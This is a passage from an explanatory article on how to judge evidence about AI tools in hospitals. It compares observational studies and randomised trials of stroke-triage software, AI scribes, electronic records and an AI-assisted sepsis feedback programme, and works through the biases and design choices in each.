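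In both groups, 10.5% of patients died in hospital. The AI group had more severe strokes but had been healthier beforehand, so equal mortality is weak evidence either way. The share who left hospital able to look after themselves was 47.1% with AI and 45.6% without. (The paper gives 7,238 patients for the group without AI, which appears to be the number who did not recover that well.) For thrombectomy alone to explain the 1.5-point gap, about three in five of the extra patients treated would have had to regain independence because of the procedure. Better health before the stroke probably explains some of the difference. Only 22.6% of patients had disability scores at six months, too few to show whether the difference lasted.

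NHS England said that around 15,000 patients had "directly benefitted" from the software, a figure that counts everyone whose doctors used it. Most of them were never candidates for thrombectomy. If the weighted odds ratio of 1.29 were entirely causal, about 195 of the 912 thrombectomies in the AI group would not have happened without the software.

### The researchers' defence, and their ties

Nagaratnam and colleagues accept that an observational study cannot prove that the software caused the improvement. They mainly argue that the biased choice of hospitals cannot explain a difference between patients in the same hospital. That is a fair point, and the two comparisons give effects of roughly similar size. The 195 procedures from the patient comparison are about one in seven of all thrombectomies at the 26 hospitals from 2022 onwards. One-seventh of a 4.6% thrombectomy rate is about 0.7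 percentage points, not far from the 0.9 to 1.3 points in the hospital comparison. But this agreement offers limited reassurance, because the network changes and the doctors' choice of patients would both make the software look better than it is.

They also argue that digital tools work only if hospitals engage with them, and that this engagement is hard to separate from the tool. The study therefore evaluated a whole programme of software, training and reorganised referrals. Referrals also did not clearly rise at every hospital that received the software. At the Royal Berkshire, already one of the country's best-performing stroke units, the share of stroke patients referred for thrombectomy went from 2.6% to 3.2% after the software arrived, a change small enough to be due to chance.

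Four authors work for Brainomix and hold share options, a fifth holds options, and three more, including the lead author, have consulting agreements with the company. An NHS award funded the study. Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley, formerly Oxford AHSN, did the analysis with clinicians independent of the company, and only three people, none with declared interests, had access to the raw data. These safeguards reduce the risk that the company influenced the results.

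However, the evaluating body had helped to deliver the programme it was judging. Brainomix wrote in 2023 that the body had supported the "spread and adoption" of the software, and Oxford Academic Health Partners describe how the body worked with the company to set up the team that introduced the tool in the Thames Valley.

### What the study supports

The evidence indicates that thrombectomy grew faster in the networks that adopted the software as part of an organised programme, by about one extra patient per hundred strokes. The software probably caused some of this extra growth, because fast image-sharing removes an obstacle at hospitals without specialists. The study does not support the claim that AI doubled the rate. Even if the software caused all of the extra growth, it would account for between a third and a little over half of the rise.

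Whether the software is worth buying depends partly on how much of the benefit it caused. Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley's *Final evaluation report of e-Stroke* (2024) put the financial benefit at 1.25 to 1.4 times the cost of implementation. On those figures, the software would not cover its cost if it caused less than about 70% to 80% of the benefit credited to it.

Later national figures don't help settle the size of the effect, because most English hospitals already had the software by early 2023 and no jump would be expected after that. NHS England says that every stroke centre in England had AI by summer 2024. Across England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the thrombectomy rate rose from 3.9% in 2023/24 to 4.4% in 2024/25, a slower rise than in previous years according to the national stroke audit, SSNAP, in its *State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025). The rate reached 4.7%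 in 2025/26, and SSNAP's *Atlas of Variation Report 2026* (2026) shows local rates from 1.9% to 9.7%. Up to 15% of patients may be eligible, and SSNAP points to round-the-clock opening, staffing and transfers between hospitals, as well as AI, as factors in how many receive the treatment.

Analysts could still get a better answer from the audit data if they knew when each of the 107 hospitals switched on its software, when the centre it refers patients to was open, and which patients had a blocked large artery. Even then, they would have to account for choices that hospitals and doctors had already made. A trial that assigns the software at random, like the one in the next section, avoids this problem.

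## How much does the answer change with the design?

Researchers can check a weak design by comparing its result with that of a stronger design on the same technology, a method called benchmarking. Forbes and Dahabreh (2020) reviewed such comparisons between propensity-score studies and randomised trials. Fewer such comparisons are possible for hospital technology, but researchers have used several designs to study both electronic health records and AI scribes. A gap between two studies' results doesn't prove that one is biased, because the studies may also differ in the product, the staff or the outcome measured.

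### The precedent of electronic health records

Hospitals chose whether to buy electronic records, as they now choose whether to buy AI, and early research compared hospitals with and without electronic records. *Electronic health records' limited successes suggest more targeted uses* (2010) found at best modest relationships between the records and quality or efficiency across many measures, and most were not significant. The exception was software that gives staff advice or warnings during care, which was associated with small gains in quality. A comparison at one point in time can't show whether the records do nothing or help hospitals that started out worse.

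Following hospitals over time partly addresses that problem. *The effect of health information technology on quality in U.S. hospitals* (2010) covers 3,401 hospitals from 2004 to 2007. Hospitals with both an electronic record and computerised ordering improved slightly more than hospitals with neither on two of six measures of care, pneumococcal vaccination and the choice of antibiotic for pneumonia. The gains were larger in academic hospitals. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *Will Adoption of Electronic Health Records Improve Quality in U.S. Hospitals?*, found that hospitals which newly adopted or upgraded to an advanced electronic record improved less on heart-attack and heart-failure care than hospitals that changed nothing. Scores for heart attacks were already high, so some upgraders may have had little room to improve. Installing a new system may also have disrupted care for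 a while.

The better design therefore did not change the main conclusion for these measures, which was that the benefit was small and patchy. Mortality is different. In the study by Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein described earlier, the link between electronic records and deaths changed over time. For each electronic function that a hospital had in 2008, the associated difference in mortality, in percentage points, was

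0.11 − 0.09 × (years since 2008).

The estimated difference in mortality reaches zero after about 15 months and is −0.34 points after five years. A researcher who compared hospitals only in 2008 would have concluded that electronic records were dangerous, while the same comparison in 2013 would have suggested that they saved lives. Only by tracking the hospitals over time can researchers see that the relationship was changing. Even then they can't be sure why, since hospitals that digitised early may have been improving for other reasons.

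### Drawing lots for AI scribes

If a lottery decides who gets a tool, the two groups would have had the same results without the tool, apart from chance. The selection-bias term in the identity is then zero on average, even if no one has measured the confounders.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial of this kind at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. They allowed only assignments that left the three groups similar in earlier note-writing time, burnout and clinic days per week. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Relative to the control group, physicians' time in notes changed by −9.5% with Nabla (95% interval −17.2% to −1.8%) and by −1.7% with DAX (−9.4% to +5.9%).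 The DAX result is compatible with no effect.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports a reduction of nearly 10%, which is the figure for Nabla, one of the two products studied. A researcher who knew only that a physician had "an AI scribe" would have found a reduction of about 5.6%, which is the average of the two products and a poor estimate for either.

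The physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. The estimates therefore measure the effect of being offered a scribe, which is what a hospital buying licences needs to know. Dividing each estimate by the share of visits in which physicians used the scribe gives an estimate of its effect on those visits, assuming that it changed nothing in the others. The result is a saving of about 32% for Nabla (9.5 / 0.295) and about 5% for DAX. Dividing the limits of the DAX interval in the same way gives a range from a 28% saving to an 18% increase.

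To run such a trial, a hospital has to buy fewer licences than it has applicants, or hold some back, and stop the control group from getting the scribe by other means. The trial can't show what happens once a whole department relies on the scribe.

### Starting everyone, but in random order

Many hospitals dislike the idea of a control group that never gets the tool. In a stepped-wedge trial, everyone gets it, but each group starts at a randomly assigned time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes one at the University of Wisconsin's health system, where 66 clinicians started using the Abridge scribe in three waves, six weeks apart.

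Suppose clinicians in such a trial spend 100 minutes a day on notes, everyone gets five minutes faster in each six-week period, and the scribe saves 20 minutes.

| Minutes a day on notes | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 100 | 75 (scribe) | 70 (scribe) | 65 (scribe) |
| Wave 2 | 100 | 95 | 70 (scribe) | 65 (scribe) |
| Wave 3 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 65 (scribe) |

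Wave 1 averages 100 minutes before the scribe and 70 after it, so a before-and-after study of those clinicians would report a saving of 30 minutes. Comparing them with the other waves in weeks 7 to 12 gives the correct answer, 20 minutes. No comparison group remains in the last six weeks.

The usual analysis gives each clinician and each period its own effect, much like the two-way regression for staggered adoption, and it can go wrong in the same way if the benefit grows with time. Randomising the order makes the trends parallel on average, but it does not make the effect constant. Afshar and Baumann checked whether the effects on well-being changed over time and found no sign that they did.

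In *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, Cheng (2026) reports that the scribe cut time spent on notes by 0.36 hours (interval 0.17 to 0.55). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives this as a daily saving, which fits the researchers' scaling of their data to an eight-hour workday. Work exhaustion fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), which the researchers did not count as significant because they had split the usual 0.05 threshold between their two main outcomes.

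The trial was randomised, but its data still had problems. Converting the software's activity logs to a standard workday produced some implausible values. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the saving in note-writing was almost unchanged, at 0.34 hours. But when they removed the top 3% for work done outside working hours, that saving shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer significant. The clinicians also knew whether they had the scribe, which could have affected their answers about exhaustion.

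To copy this design, a health system has to randomize the start dates and keep to them, even when the most eager clinicians ask to go first. It must also train each wave on time and measure the outcome the same way throughout. The design provides little evidence about long-term effects, because no control group remains once the last wave starts.

### When physicians choose the scribe

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI scribe DAX at Stanford's emergency department, where physicians decided patient by patient whether to turn it on and did so in 18.2% of 10,344 visits. Documentation during the shift took an average of 173 seconds with the scribe and 254 without it, a gap of 81 seconds. Adjusting for the patient's age, urgency, number of diagnoses and area of the department, and for differences between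 physicians, reduced the gap to 72.6 seconds (interval 63.8 to 81.4), or about 28%.

The physicians did not choose at random which patients to see with the scribe. Patients seen with it were less likely to be admitted (9.7% against 15%) and about three times as likely to be seen by video. Adjustment removed only about a tenth of the raw gap, and it could not account for whether a patient told a short, clear story.

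Preiksaitis and colleagues ran three kinds of check for this. First, they compared time spent on orders and messages, which easier patients might shorten but a scribe should not change, and found little difference. This is useful evidence, though a patient who needs the usual number of orders can still be easy to write up. They also refitted the model in several ways, for example by allowing for a trend over time. Finally, they added the patient's sex, ethnicity and language, which changed the estimate only slightly, to 71.7 seconds. But these versions can adjust only for what the records contain, so they can't allow for the patient with the short, clear story.

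The remaining check rules out chance, but they wrongly treat it as evidence against confounding. They shuffled the scribe labels at random among each physician's visits 200 times, found an average effect near zero, and concluded that confounding alone was unlikely to explain the result. Suppose a physician spends 250 seconds on notes for each complicated patient and 150 for each simple one, and uses a useless scribe only for the simple ones. The real data would show a saving of 100 seconds, all of it selection bias. Shuffling the labels mixes simple and complicated patients in both groups, so the average saving falls to zero. It would also fall to zero if the scribe had really saved the 100 seconds, so the check can't distinguish confounding from a real effect.

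The researchers calculate that the scribe would save 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients. This assumes the scribe would help as much with patients for whom physicians chose not to use it. At the actual rate of use, the saving is between four and five minutes.

### Do the scribe studies agree?

The table puts the propensity-weighted Chicago study by Pearlman and colleagues and the Stanford study beside the UCLA trial.

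| Study | Who decided | Product | Change in note time | Share of visits with the scribe | Implied change in those visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Lottery | Nabla | −9.5% | 29.5% | −32% |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Lottery | DAX | −1.7% | 33.5% | −5% |
| Pearlman and colleagues | Clinicians | Abridge | −15.9% | 48% | −33% |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | Physicians, at each visit | DAX | Not reported for all visits | 18.2% | −28% |

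Weaker designs do not consistently give larger estimates. Most of the gap between Chicago and Nabla's result at UCLA disappears after allowing for how often clinicians used the scribe. Chicago's estimate is also close to that of the Wisconsin trial of the same product. Clinicians in that trial typically saw 50 patients a week, so if they worked four or five days, 0.36 hours a day is roughly two minutes per patient, compared with 1.8 at Chicago. The two estimates may be close because both groups were volunteers and the Chicago researchers adjusted for how long each clinician had previously spent on notes.

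The DAX results are harder to interpret because Stanford's 28% is at the very edge of the range consistent with the UCLA trial. Selection by Stanford's physicians is one explanation, but emergency visits also differ from clinic appointments, and the software had probably changed by the time of the Stanford study.

Randomised trials also disagree with each other. TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements* reports that clinicians in a randomised trial of DAX saved an average of 2.5 hours a week of after-hours documentation. That looks much better than the result for DAX at UCLA. Selection cannot explain the difference, which is probably due to the outcome measured, the version of the software or the clinicians.

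The simplest studies tend to overstate the scribe's effect. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* includes a before-and-after study in which 12 dermatologists cut documentation by 22%, and a 28.8% reduction among 19 clinicians selected because they used the scribe in more than 60% of visits. It also includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. A before-and-after comparison would put the scribe's effect at 0.5 minutes, but difference-in-differences puts it at 0.2 because it subtracts the 0.3-minute drop among non-users.

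The way researchers measure time can matter as much as their choice of comparison group. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, software logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic.

A larger observational study gave a smaller estimate than the Wisconsin trial. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites this multi-site study, in which scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record per eight hours of scheduled patient time (interval 9.1 to 17.7). The trial's saving was about 22 minutes in notes alone. One reason may be that the Wisconsin clinicians used the scribe for most of their notes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports the largest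 savings among clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits, although those clinicians chose to use it that often.

### Stroke software

The English and Swedish studies of stroke software described earlier found very different time savings, 64 and 21 minutes, and neither had randomised start dates. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) did randomise them, in a stepped-wedge trial of stroke-triage software. This design suits stroke networks because engineers can rarely install software and train staff at every hospital in the same week, so hospitals usually have to start at different times anyway.

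Randomising a few hospitals gives limited certainty, however many patients they treat. If four hospitals start using the software on four different dates, there are only 24 possible orders. Even if the software has no effect, one time in 24 the actual order will make it look better than any of the other 23 would have, so a test based on the order alone cannot give a p-value below about 0.04.

Randomly assigning hospitals to use AI or not doesn't remove the bias, described earlier, that comes from studying only the patients whom doctors selected for clot removal. Counting every stroke patient who arrives avoids this bias, but most of them could never benefit, so the effect is harder to detect.

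### Randomising doctors in a sepsis trial

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomise whole groups of patients, such as everyone treated by one doctor or hospital. This is necessary when doctors learn from the AI, because they cannot avoid applying what they learned to their next patient.

In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Boussina, Allison and colleagues randomised 66 emergency physicians at two University of California, San Diego hospitals. A language model read each sepsis patient's record at discharge and judged whether the care met SEP-1, a 63-step US quality measure. Physicians in the intervention group got an email about every case, and sometimes a phone call from the director of the sepsis programme. Control physicians got feedback only on the cases the hospital sampled for its official reports, usually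 three to four months later.

Among 301 patients, 82.9% of the intervention group and 70.1% of the control group received care that met the measure. The statistical model estimated the difference at 13.0 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 23.4). The researchers had assumed a starting rate of 65% when planning the trial. If that was the true rate beforehand, a before-and-after study would have put the programme's effect at about 18 points, which is five too high.

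Nearly all of the difference came from one step, a large dose of intravenous fluid. Sixteen of 121 control patients failed the measure on this step, compared with three of 180 in the intervention group. Among the remaining patients, about 16% of each group failed the measure. A doctor may give less fluid under the measure if the record contains a reason, such as heart failure. The amount of fluid patients received did not differ significantly between the groups, so the emails may have taught physicians to write down their reasons, as the researchers acknowledge. Deaths and intensive-care admissions did not differ significantly either, but the trial was too small to detect a plausible difference.

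Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so a cluster trial contains less information than its number of patients suggests. The usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per cluster and the ICC (intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. The ICC here was 0.018 and the 53 physicians in the analysis had about 5.7 patients each, so the design effect is 1.08. The 301 patients were worth about 278 independent ones, a small loss.

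Randomising doctors within the same department can shrink the measured effect. Residents, who are doctors in training, provided more than 95% of care at one of the two hospitals, and they work with many supervising physicians. A resident who learns to document fluids from a physician who receives the emails will probably do the same when working with a control physician. Randomising the two hospitals would have avoided this, but would have left only one hospital in each group.

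The trial also cannot separate the effect of the language model from that of the emails and calls. A nurse who reviewed every case at discharge might have achieved the same result at a higher price. The director who phoned physicians in the intervention group was also one of the three people who made the final judgement on whether each case met the measure, so he may have known which group some cases belonged to.

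### Comparing patients on either side of an alert

The 2024 study of Epic's deterioration index used a regression discontinuity design. This design relies on a cut-off that the hospital has already set, such as the score that triggers an alert, so it doesn't need random assignment.

Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and without an alert the risk of death in per cent is 0.2 times the score. An alert at 60 lowers the risk by three percentage points. Patients who trigger it have an average risk of 13%, compared with 6% for everyone else, so a simple comparison makes the alert look deadly. Comparing scores of 60 to 70 with scores of 50 to 60 gives 10% against 11%, which is in the right direction but still understates the benefit, because the alerted patients are iller. Drawing a line through the results on each side and extending both to exactly 60 gives 9% against 12%, the true effect.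 The equation is

Y = a + b·(s − 60) + c·D + d·(s − 60)·D

where s is the score, D is 1 for patients at or above 60, and c is the jump at the cut-off. This has the same form as the interrupted time series described earlier, with the patient's score in place of the month.

To use the method, a hospital has to fix the threshold in advance, store every score and record what staff did. No other intervention may start at the same score. If a score of 60 also brings a more senior doctor to the bedside under a separate rule, the design measures the combined effect of the two. Staff must also be unable to push patients' scores across the threshold. Worried nurses may check a patient's vital signs more often, which gives the score more chances to cross the threshold, so the patients just above it may be the ones who worried the nurses most. An unusually large number of patients just above the threshold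 is a warning sign.

The estimate applies only to patients near the cut-off. It can't show whether the alert helps someone who scores 95, whom staff would probably have noticed anyway, or whether the hospital should move the cut-off to 40. It also misses effects shared by patients on both sides of the cut-off. If frequent alarms tire the nurses, patients who score 30 get worse care too, and the jump at 60 doesn't include that harm.

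### The case against relying only on trials

Trials need many hospitals to detect an effect on deaths. Suppose an AI tool lowers mortality from 12% to 11%, each hospital treats 500 relevant patients, and hospitals' underlying rates vary as much as in the earlier example of regression to the mean. A trial that randomised hospitals and compared their death rates once would need about 400 hospitals for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Using each hospital's rate from the year before as a baseline would cut this to about 130, if the underlying rates are stable. RWJBarnabas has only 12 hospitals. The number needed is probably one reason why the trials described here measure minutes and paperwork rather than deaths.

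Medical AI studies often measure what is easy to measure. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 789 evaluations of language models that nominally concerned treatment, and found that nearly nine in ten did not judge the models against what happened to real patients. Randomising the users would not fix this choice of what to measure.

Software also changes faster than journals publish. The San Diego trial's results came out in June 2026, but it used a small model that Meta released in July 2024. Vendors can change a product partway through a trial. Afshar and Baumann point out that nobody could guarantee their scribe worked the same way in week 15 as in week 2, so they checked the usage data every two weeks for sudden shifts. A two-month trial may also miss effects that take years to appear, and the history of electronic records suggests that results from the early months can be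 misleading.

The people and hospitals that agree to take part in a study are rarely typical. Clinicians could join the Wisconsin trial only if they were willing to use the scribe, owned an Apple phone, completed the training and saw at least 20 patients a week. Randomizing among them gives an unbiased estimate for keen, busy clinicians, but a hospital that makes the scribe compulsory may not see the same effect. The health system has since extended the scribe to 556 clinicians, who use it for 64% of suitable notes, compared with a typical 71% in the trial, so interest does not seem to have fallen sharply outside the first group.

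These are good reasons to use other designs as well, but they do not make it more reliable to compare hospitals that chose AI with hospitals that did not. That comparison also goes out of date, and it adds selection bias, which readers cannot see. A trial's limits are easier to spot because its report describes who took part and for how long. There are still few trials. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of AI note-taking tools, found two randomised trials and ten cohort or observational studies.

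More hospitals could run trials at little extra cost. A health system with 200 scribe licences and 500 applicants has to turn 300 people away, and it usually does so by seniority, department or speed of reply. If it drew lots instead, the 300 would be a fair control group until more licences arrived.
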